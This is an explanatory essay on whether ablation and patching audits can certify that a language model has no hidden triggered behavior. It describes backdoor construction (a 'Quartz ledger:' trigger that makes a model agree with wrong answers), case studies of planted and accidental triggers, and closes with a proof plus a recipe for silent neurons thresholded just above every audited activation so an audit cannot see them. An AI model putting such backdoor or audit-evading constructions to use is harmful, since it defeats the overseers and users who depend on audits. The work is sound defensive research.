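# Can interventions on test inputs certify that a neural network has no hidden conditional behavior?

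## The question and its terms

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Researchers can test what the network does by running it on examples and looking at the answers. They can also switch off parts of the network, or replace the activity in one part with activity from another run, and record what changes. Doing this over a collection of test inputs is called an interventional audit. The question is whether such an audit can certify that a network has no behavior that appears only under conditions absent from those inputs.

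Suppose a bank hires an auditor to examine a language model before it goes into the bank's software. The auditor has the model's full weights and ten thousand test prompts. On every prompt, the auditor switches off each part of the model in turn, then replaces that part's activity with activity from other prompts. The model's answers are good, and each change that follows an intervention has an innocent explanation. The bank then asks the auditor to sign a statement that the model contains no hidden behavior.

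### What the auditor does to the network

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the lists. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The model ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the working parts of a layer are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how heads and blocks pass information to each other through a shared running total called the residual stream. Each takes its input from the stream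 and adds its output back.

A component is any part of the network that an auditor can intervene on, whether a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in the space of internal values. Its activation is the value or vector it produces on a given run. Activations change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, to see what depends on it. Patching copies a component's activation from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. Both are easiest to see in a network small enough to compute by hand. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

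h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

with output y = h₁ + 2h₂. The test set holds two inputs, A = (5, 1) and B = (4, 2). On A the neurons produce 6 and 4, so the output is 14. On B they produce 6 and 2, and the output is 10. To patch h₂ from B into A, the auditor runs B and saves the 2, then runs A again and overwrites the 4 with the saved 2. The output is now 6 + 4 = 10, which is exactly the answer for B. The whole difference between the two answers passes through h₂.

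The table gives the output on A under each kind of replacement.

| Replacement | Output when h₁ is replaced | Output when h₂ is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 14 | 14 |
| Zero | 8 | 6 |
| Average over A and B | 14 | 12 |
| Value from B | 14 | 10 |

Zero ablation shows that the neuron h₁ supplies 6 of the 14 units of output. Mean and resample ablation (the last two rows) show no effect, because A and B happen to have the same sum and h₁ is 6 on both. An effect appears when the input (9, 1) is added to the test set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen distribution and preserve whatever is constant across it.

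Zero has no special meaning for most components, and inserting it can push a network into internal states that no real input produces. Averages have a milder version of this problem. Makou and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the center, where there are no actual activations. Resample ablation inserts only values that the component actually takes, but the auditor has to find suitable inputs to take them from, and a single replacement provides little evidence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore recommends averaging the effects of many replacements, which differs from inserting one average activation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that can change the outcome and that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the measure of change, and the reference distribution.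 A claim that ablating a component does nothing is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

Patching in a real model follows the same steps as in the toy one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks whether the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome". Repeating this for every component shows where the model processes the landmark. It doesn't show where the model processes the language of the prompt, because both prompts are in English. To find that, the researcher would use saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead.

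A patch and a resample ablation are mechanically the same operation, but a patch uses a donor that differs in a chosen respect, while a resample ablation draws its donor from a distribution. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and notes that other researchers also use "activation patch" for ablations.

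Experiments like these often yield a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out a given behavior. Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's output when the auditor ablates everything else. A circuit is therefore always defined relative to a task and a set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching relies on particular prompt distributions and does not show how the model behaves outside them.

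### Conditions, triggers and backdoors

The test distribution is the source of the ten thousand prompts, perhaps logs of real use or a public benchmark. A hidden conditional behavior appears only under a condition that the test inputs do not meet. Whether a behavior is hidden therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the network. A behavior can be hidden from one auditor and obvious to another whose prompts happen to meet the condition.

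The trigger is the input feature or situation that switches the behavior on. If someone planted the behavior on purpose, it is called a backdoor or, in much of the security literature, a trojan. Khilar (2026) builds a small backdoor in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar trained language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" in front and changed the target so that the model would agree with the user's suggestion. If the user suggests Quito, the model answers "Lima" without the phrase and "Quito" with it. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly every triggered prompt and leaves accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged, at about 0.88.

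To find that phrase by testing, the auditor has to guess it. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model that Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. The auditor has ten thousand prompts. Near-variants of the phrase may also work, which would slightly improve the auditor's chances, but an attacker has good reason to choose a phrase that the auditor is unlikely to try. According to the glossary of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), a trigger must be rare in normal operation to succeed, because users would otherwise grow suspicious.

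Triggers can take forms other than phrases. Starting in 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program called TrojAI, whose evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image triggers that worked only in one part of the picture or only in one color, and others that were a sepia tone over the whole image. For language models, it warns of triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context, which no list of suspicious strings would contain.

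Whether a conditional behavior was planted and whether it is harmful are separate questions. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model, planted a nine-token Latin trigger during training that switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this model because the backdoor is harmless. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, although the words were irrelevant to the coding tasks. According to The Hacker News (2025), the model produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such words, and code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare quotes the security company's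 guess that the model picked up the association unintentionally from politically slanted training. If so, the behavior is harmful but is not a backdoor. It also changes only how often the model writes insecure code, so no single output can reveal it. Distinguishing 19% from 27.2% by the usual statistical standards takes about 400 samples of each kind, and testers must first think to include Tibet in the prompts.

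Hidden conditional behavior is different from ordinary error. Khilar's models get about 12% of ordinary questions wrong, and a test set measures that rate directly because it contains the kind of input on which the errors occur. In practice the two are easy to confuse. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had found a class of images that the network handled badly. The evaluators responded by building models with high accuracy, and the competing teams responded by filtering their detections.

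Adversarial examples are more closely related to backdoors. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave. An attacker can usually construct one even for a network that nobody has tampered with, by searching for a small change to an input that alters the network's answer. Training puts a backdoor into the network, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial example afterwards. Reese and colleagues concede that the two are very similar in behavior, and that other researchers have used adversarial perturbations as triggers. The difference in origin matters a great deal to someone investigating sabotage, but much less to someone signing a statement about what the network will do. If the statement covers all inputs, an adversarial example breaks it just as a backdoor would.

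### The trouble with "Respond Spanish:"

Most language models will answer a question in Spanish if it is preceded by the words "Respond Spanish:". Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of backdoored models, ask whether that makes the phrase a backdoor, and answer that mechanistically it sort of is one. A few tokens at the start of the input switch the model into a mode that does not appear without them. If the auditor's prompts are all in English and none asks for another language, the Spanish mode also fits the definition of a hidden conditional behavior.

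A useful language model's behavior consists largely of conditionals that nobody objects to. It writes verse when a user wants verse and stops when told to stop. An auditor therefore cannot certify that a model has no conditional behavior, because that is false of every model worth auditing. The claim that it has no hidden conditional behavior is also false, because no test set meets every condition that the model responds to. The auditor needs a specification that states which outputs are unacceptable on which inputs. Hughes and colleagues even say that defense is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective.

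*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that without structural information about the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in the data naturally. A network that learned from poisoned images that a small patch means "stop sign" has done the same thing as one that learned from clean images that a red octagon means "stop sign".

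Khilar's work somewhat weakens the claim of Hughes and colleagues, because its method searches for triggers without a specification of the bad behavior. It compares a suspect model with its original version and several clean retrainings, which provide a baseline, and ranks tokens by how unusually the suspect's weights respond to them. This identifies a token to which the suspect is oddly sensitive, but someone still has to try the token and judge the result, which requires a specification.

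Some specifications forbid an output whatever the prompt. Others require some property of the output to stay the same when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. An example of the second kind is "The model names the correct capital whatever phrase precedes the question." A model that still names Lima as the capital of Peru after "Respond Spanish:" meets this specification, and one that names Quito after "Quartz ledger:" violates it. The behavior CrowdStrike found violates a similar specification, that political words in the prompt should not affect the security of the code.

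A specification covers only what its writer thought of. Reese and colleagues describe trojaned language models that answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one suited to the user's question. A checker that tests only correctness would pass all of those answers.

### What a certificate has to state

A certificate is a checkable guarantee made up of a claim, the inputs it covers, its error bound and its assumptions. A certificate for the bank's model might read as follows.

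- **Claim:** the model violates specification S on at most one input in a thousand.
- **Inputs covered:** prompts from the same source as the ten thousand test prompts.
- **Error bound:** 99% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the audit would have come out clean less than 1% of the time.
- **Assumptions:** the auditor drew the prompts independently and at random, the checker for S makes no mistakes, and the bank will run the same weights that the auditor tested.

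Another party can dispute any line of this guarantee. The bank may find that its customers write prompts quite different from those the guarantee covers, in which case it is still true but no longer useful. The sentence the bank wanted signed has no specification, bound or assumption, and it implicitly covers all inputs.

Much good work in AI security produces evidence rather than a certificate. Evidence raises confidence by an amount that depends on how likely a clean result would have been if the model did have a hidden behavior. An audit that would catch half of the behaviors the bank worries about doubles the odds in the model's favor when it comes out clean. To certify the model on that basis, the auditor would have to establish that the audit does catch half, and it is hard to see how to do that for triggers nobody has imagined. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set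 up a dedicated red team (people who attack a system to find its flaws) or a certification body to test models before critical use. Approval from such a body could be valuable and still be evidence in this sense, since the same report accepts that a detector can always miss a trojan.

### Detecting, recovering, removing

Work on hidden behavior has three goals, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another. Detection means determining whether a model has a hidden behavior. Trigger recovery means finding the condition that activates it. Removal means eliminating the behavior without damaging the rest of the model.

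Recovering a trigger is enough to detect a backdoor, because anyone can test the candidate trigger on the model and observe the result. Khilar concludes that if no efficient auditor can detect a cryptographic backdoor, none can recover its trigger either. However, detecting a backdoor does not guarantee that its trigger can be recovered. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models but hard to recover the triggers consistently.

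Knowing the trigger also doesn't tell anyone how to remove the behavior. When Khilar restored every weight that had helped to identify the trigger to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Those weights carried a trace of the trigger but weren't the ones that acted on it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues removal without a known trigger. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. They say that treatment always reduces ordinary accuracy, with no benefit if the model was clean, and that it may only make a trojaned model's hidden behavior rarer or milder.

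The auditor is asked to sign a statement that relies on a detector finding nothing, which is the weakest evidence a detector can provide. An alarm gives the bank something to investigate, but a negative result is informative only to the extent that the auditor knows what the detector misses.

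## What ablation and patching establish about the inputs tested

Ablation and patching can show in fine detail how a backdoor works if the researcher knows the trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the effect of Gaperon-8B's harmless Latin trigger through all 32 layers of the model.

### Following the Latin trigger through the network

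The researchers measured how French the output is by taking the model's average score for a set of French tokens and subtracting its average score for a set of English tokens. They computed this logit difference (LD) at the last position in the text, where the model picks the next token. A positive value means that the French tokens score higher on average.

Each experiment takes three runs. The first is an English text followed by the trigger. Researchers call this the clean run, which is confusing here, because it is the one with the backdoor switched on. The second, the corrupt run, uses the same text but puts random noise in place of the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens, so the model goes back to English. The third repeats the corrupt run with one change: a single component gets back the activation it had in the clean run. If French returns, that component carries part of the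 effect. The formula for how much is

recovery = 100% × (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt)

The median logit difference was about +5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise in its place, a gap of 6.4. A component that raises the logit difference from −0.9 to +2.3 closes half of that gap, so its recovery is 50%.

The researchers ran most experiments on 100 English prompts and averaged over five draws of noise for each. As a control, they put the nine trigger tokens in random order to separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of having odd Latin fragments in the text. French scored higher than English on 98% of the triggered prompts and on 12% of the scrambled ones.

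The researchers found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%. On scrambled prompts, all 128 heads they examined in these layers had effects near zero. The model's response to the trigger depends strongly on the order of tokens within each of the three Latin words but fairly little on the order of the words. Only a complete reversal of the words lowered the success rate much, from 99% to 70%.

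The signal then stays at the last position through the middle of the network, where it is hard to recognize. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish French from English based on activations. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer removed all or nearly all of the French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that ordinarily distinguishes French from English. This conclusion is weaker than their other findings because they also measured the ordinary French direction to be unstable in those layers. Even if that conclusion is wrong, someone scanning the middle layers for French-like activity would have missed the backdoor.

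The MLP block in the last layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. An attention layer in the middle accounts for another 22%, though this varies a lot between prompts, and the researchers could not work out what the layer does.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues report comparable success with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads, which would be around 30 heads in a model with as many as Gaperon-8B, cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90%. But measuring that rate requires having the trigger.

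### The same measurements without the trigger

Every step that located the circuit in Gaperon-8B used triggered prompts. An auditor might have the same 100 English texts and the same tools, but without the Latin trigger. The researchers did not run this experiment as an audit, so what follows is an inference from their results.

The recovery formula fails first. On an English text without the trigger, the logit difference is about −0.7. Replacing some ordinary words with noise leaves the model writing English or garbage, so the formula's numerator and denominator both shrink toward zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such scores can take extreme values when the denominator is small. The Gaperon researchers had this problem with scrambled prompts, so they used raw logit differences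 there instead of percentages.

The auditor could choose another measure, such as the score of the correct English word. Ablating the heads in layers 3 to 7 would show what those heads do for English text. Ablating the last MLP would probably have a large effect, because that block helps to produce the next word with or without a trigger. These findings would be correct but would give the auditor no reason to consider French.

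The scrambled control comes close to this experiment. Its prompts contained all nine trigger tokens in the wrong order. The heads had no measurable effect, and patching any MLP layer left the logit difference in a narrow range, from −0.76 to −1.01. An auditor who had guessed all nine tokens but not their order would still have found no circuit, though they might have wondered why 12% of those prompts leaned toward French.

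Knowing the trigger isn't always enough to find a clear circuit either. The researchers knew both trigger phrases planted in Gaperon-8B, but the method produced a clear circuit for only one. The same experiments on the other, which switches English to German, gave noisy curves that they could not interpret. They blame the training data, which they estimate was less than 1% German.

### What one intervention supports

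An intervention supports a claim about how much a component matters, given the inputs tested and the way activations were replaced. For the last MLP in Gaperon-8B, the claim is that it accounts for about 63% of the shift to French on English prompts followed by the trigger, when the rest of the network runs on a noised trigger.

The Gaperon researchers repeated some of their measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words instead of noise, to see how much the results depended on the replacement. The overall finding held, and in layers 7 and later the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words. The noise had corrupted the text so badly that the next few layers couldn't use the restored activation. In six of the ten outputs the researchers inspected, the noised model produced things like repeated characters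 and HTML tags.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts designed to get around refusals.

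Joshi and colleagues explain the restriction using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, an auditor who never uses the trigger may be unable to tell a network with a backdoor from one without. The next section shows exactly when this happens.

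Ablation can show that a component matters for a task without showing that it is specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. These components were important for nearly all the tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but much less consistent from one extraction to another within the same task. An auditor who tries to label each component with its function and then look for any left over will find that many of the largest components have several functions.

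### What an average leaves out

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average faithfulness over a test set, but an average can hide rare behavior. If a circuit reproduces the model perfectly on 9,999 prompts and fails completely on one, its average score is 0.9999. That is an excellent result for understanding a typical computation, but someone looking for a backdoor needs to find the one prompt where the circuit failed.

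uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the bad cases directly. They took three well-known circuits from small models:

- **Indirect object:** given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** given a sentence about an event that began in a certain year, the model should complete the closing year with a later one.
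- **Docstring:** the model should name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

The test for each task paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 donor inputs, making a million pairs. The donor input supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each pair, the KL divergence measured how far apart the full model's and the circuit's predicted probability distributions were, with zero meaning they were identical.

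| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The greater-than circuit made the same first choice as the model even on its ten worst pairs. The indirect-object circuit did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. They did not confirm this, but if they are right, it is a natural and harmless example of the hidden conditional behavior an auditor worries about. The pattern was visible only because the test set's eight objects happened to include romantic ones.

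Some of the docstring failures occurred because information from the replacement activations affected the answer. Seven of the ten worst pairs shared a single donor, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit kept predicting "file" even though the word was not in the actual input. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also mixed inputs and donors more freely than the original researchers had, which made the test harsher. The worst-case numbers therefore reflect both real gaps in the circuits and side effects of the replacement. They also cover only inputs that the same templates could generate.

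Averaging also causes problems earlier, during the search for the circuit. The standard methods score every connection on every example, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring connections. If a connection is decisive on one example in a thousand and has no effect on the others, its average score is a thousandth of its score on that example. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that, for this reason, a mechanism used by only a small subset of examples may be only partly recovered.

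They also show that a circuit can score well even when it combines more than one mechanism. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they extracted one circuit for addition and another for tracking which object is in which box. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one. Each circuit was nearly useless for the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. They then extracted a single circuit from an even mix of the two datasets. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the specialized circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with the specialized circuit's 0.60. Someone who saw only the mixed data and the good scores could easily have taken this circuit for one mechanism, when it was mostly two mechanisms side by side.

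A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strict the test is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this with a test that keeps only the selected connections, and found that the lenient version could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Simplified models and stand-ins

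A circuit still contains real parts of the network. Researchers often go further and replace part of the network with something simpler that they can read, then reason about the replacement. Their conclusions apply to the original network only if the replacement behaves like the original part on the inputs that matter.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Attention heads compare vectors to determine how much weight to give each token, and the researchers compressed those vectors to as few as four dimensions. On strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, the compressed model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original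 was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

Another simplification, which forced the attention head to look only at its top choice, made the opposite error. It matched the original on everything except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. This error is more worrying for an audit, because an auditor who studied the simplified model would conclude that the network handles deep nesting better than it does.

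The effect also appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code. When the researchers compressed one attention head at a time, the compressed model consistently agreed with the original less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, compressing one particular head left 75% agreement on Java and as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. But the researchers found no clear loss of agreement on Java code nested more deeply than the training data.

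Friedman and colleagues offer an explanation. Compression of this kind keeps the directions along which activations vary most over a chosen set of inputs, but a feature that varies little on those inputs can still be essential on others. A feature that responds only to a trigger absent from those inputs might not vary at all, in which case the compression would discard it first. Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty when, for a long time, they studied the retina with simple bars and grids. No number of these could have revealed the function of retinal cells that respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

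The most popular stand-in at present is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a recognizable concept. A transcoder is similar, but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can't normally check whether the learned directions are the ones the model uses, because the true directions are unknown. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a transformer built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few directions from a fixed, known dictionary. Although these conditions are close to ideal for a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoders scored only 0.365 to 0.469 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders did better in every configuration. Real language models have no such known dictionary,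 so there is little reason to expect a better match there.

A sparse autoencoder can still preserve what the model predicts, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that tests whether it does. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, allow only features that appeared in a calibration sample, and show that

R(model) ≤ R(stand-in) + ε + Δη

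R is the average prediction loss, and ε is the average change in loss caused by the autoencoder's reconstruction. The last term accounts for features missing from the calibration sample. In that term, η is the probability that a new input needs one of these features, and Δ is the most the loss could then change. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal got informative bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

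Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal rightly include a separate term, η, for missing features. But η is a probability under the distribution from which the researchers sampled. If the trigger never occurs in that distribution, the features that respond to it add nothing to η, and the bound is the same with or without a backdoor. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also make clear that they measure whether predictions are preserved, not whether the autoencoder's features cause the model's behavior.

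Auditors can depend less on a stand-in for the model by using it only to generate hypotheses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about transcoders that span many layers. Researchers accept such a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the model's, which is purely behavioral evidence. But they can take a feature from the transcoder, manipulate it inside the original model, and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Predictions from a bad stand-in would tend to fail. This check protects an auditor from believing in mechanisms that aren't there, but not from missing a mechanism that the stand-in lacks, because the auditor then has no prediction to test.

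Barez and colleagues apply this to deception. If researchers find no deception circuit in a stand-in, that finding may not hold for the original, which could compute the same outputs in a different way. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much they searched, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores, and avoid saying that none exists.

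### Whether circuits carry over to new inputs

Networks generalize, so they probably don't build a new mechanism for every phrasing. If a network uses the same mechanisms on all other inputs as it does on the test inputs, the findings of an interventional audit apply well beyond its test set.

Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words appeared to have different structures but were largely interchangeable in use. Connections that the search selected for only one frequency band helped almost as much on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Much of the apparent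 difference between circuits was noise from the search procedure.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found something similar for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In the accepted account, this circuit finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The researchers added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the example so that both names occurred twice and the model should fail under this account. The model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit they extracted for the altered prompts had the same components as the original and 92% of the same connections. With a third "Mary", the overlap in connections was 85%.

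However, in the same study, the circuit's components carried over to the new inputs, but the circuit no longer predicted how the model would behave on them. Faithfulness here is the circuit's score divided by the model's, so the ideal is 1. The original circuit's faithfulness was 0.90 on ordinary prompts, 1.29 with two Marys and 2.59 with three. As the prompts became harder, the full model's confidence fell while the isolated circuit's stayed high. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Replacing everything outside the circuit had cut off the information about Mary's repetition and left only the information about John's, which largely determined the circuit's answer.

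Other studies find that circuits transfer less well. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In the steepest drop they describe, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on box-task prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the indirect-object task cluster by prompt format. The same component copies the name in the final step of each circuit, but the information it receives depends on the order of the names.

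These results conflict less than they appear to, because Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts. In Rai and colleagues' simplest task, which is also a form of copying, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Circuits seem to survive a change of vocabulary more reliably than a change of structure. The choice of method also matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuits with a proved form of stability, which changed less when researchers extracted them again from shifted image datasets.

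In the largest model that Makou and colleagues tested, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what the common-word circuits used. They did not find the same pattern in a second task. Where it does hold, an auditor who tests only easy, typical inputs will find the circuits that transfer worst to other inputs.

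Makou and colleagues also ran a control that resembles a backdoor. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when it contained one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when it contained another. In six of these models, the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit search correctly found two mechanisms. These methods can therefore recognize behavior that depends on a condition, but in this test the search was given examples of both cues.

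Even if the optimistic view were entirely right and every circuit carried over to every new input of its kind, an auditor could still miss a backdoor in a part of the network they had never had reason to examine. An auditor who understood the circuit a model uses to answer questions about capitals could predict how it would answer such questions in unfamiliar wording, as long as nothing else in the network interfered. That would make a certificate for that one task much easier to write, but the auditor would still have to show that nothing else interferes.

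Hidden conditional behavior may also use a familiar part of the network. In Gaperon-8B, the last layer handles the trigger's signal in the same way as the signal from real French text. A researcher could have used French prompts to work out how the model writes French, then confirmed the explanation on novels, recipes and legal contracts. The explanation would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed that three Latin words also make the model write French.

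## Why a pathway that never activates leaves no trace

Without the Latin trigger, an auditor of Gaperon-8B would have no reason to suspect the circuit that responds to it. It is natural to hope that better experiments on the same prompts would fix this. A short argument shows that they cannot produce a certificate covering all inputs:

1. The record of an interventional audit depends only on the states that the network's components pass through during the audit, including the runs with interventions.
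2. A second network of the same shape can agree with the first on all of those states and differ elsewhere.
3. One of the two networks has the unwanted behavior and the other does not.

The auditor therefore can't tell which of the two networks produced the record. Any certification rule that passes the good network also passes the bad one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this for audits based only on outputs, and concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as internal signals. Ablation and patching provide internal signals, so it matters whether the argument also applies to them.

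### The proof

We represent the network as a list of components, ordered so that each one comes after the components that feed into it. Each component has a rule that turns its incoming values into an activation. On each run, the auditor supplies a test input and may replace some components' activations. A replacement is either a fixed number, such as zero, or a value calculated from saved activations, such as a copy from another run or an average. The record holds every component's activation on every run.

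Let N be this network and N′ another with the same components and connections but different weights. If, whenever a component of N followed its own rule during the audit, the corresponding rule in N′ gives the same result for the same incoming values, then the same audit of N′ produces an identical record.

The proof goes through the runs in order and, within each run, through the components in order. Suppose the two records match up to some point. There are three cases for the next component.

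- If it holds part of the test input, its value matches because the auditor gives both networks the same input.
- If the auditor overrides it, the replacement is a fixed number or comes from saved activations, which match so far.
- If it follows its own rule, its incoming values match so far, and by assumption the two rules agree on those values.

The records therefore match at this component too, and so at every later one, including the output. Even if an auditor chooses each experiment based on earlier results, those results are the same for both networks, so the next experiment is also the same. If the auditor chooses at random, the same random draws lead to the same experiments.

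The proof holds for any number of experiments, however ingenious the auditor is. N′ can even be constructed after the audit, by looking up which states the network visited and making N′ agree with it on those states. This is enough to defeat a certificate, because a certificate has to hold for every network consistent with the record. A real saboteur has a harder task, because they must guess in advance which states the auditor will reach.

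### Building the second network

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version they added neurons of the form

h = ReLU(u·x − b)

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, x is the vector entering an MLP block, and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the largest value that u·x reached on any benchmark prompt. The neurons were therefore at zero on all of those prompts, and the models' decisions did not change. Liu and Chen calculated b from ordinary runs only, and some interventions did switch the neurons on. To satisfy the assumption in the proof, a builder would take the largest value over the intervened runs as well. An audit has finitely many runs, so there always is a largest value.

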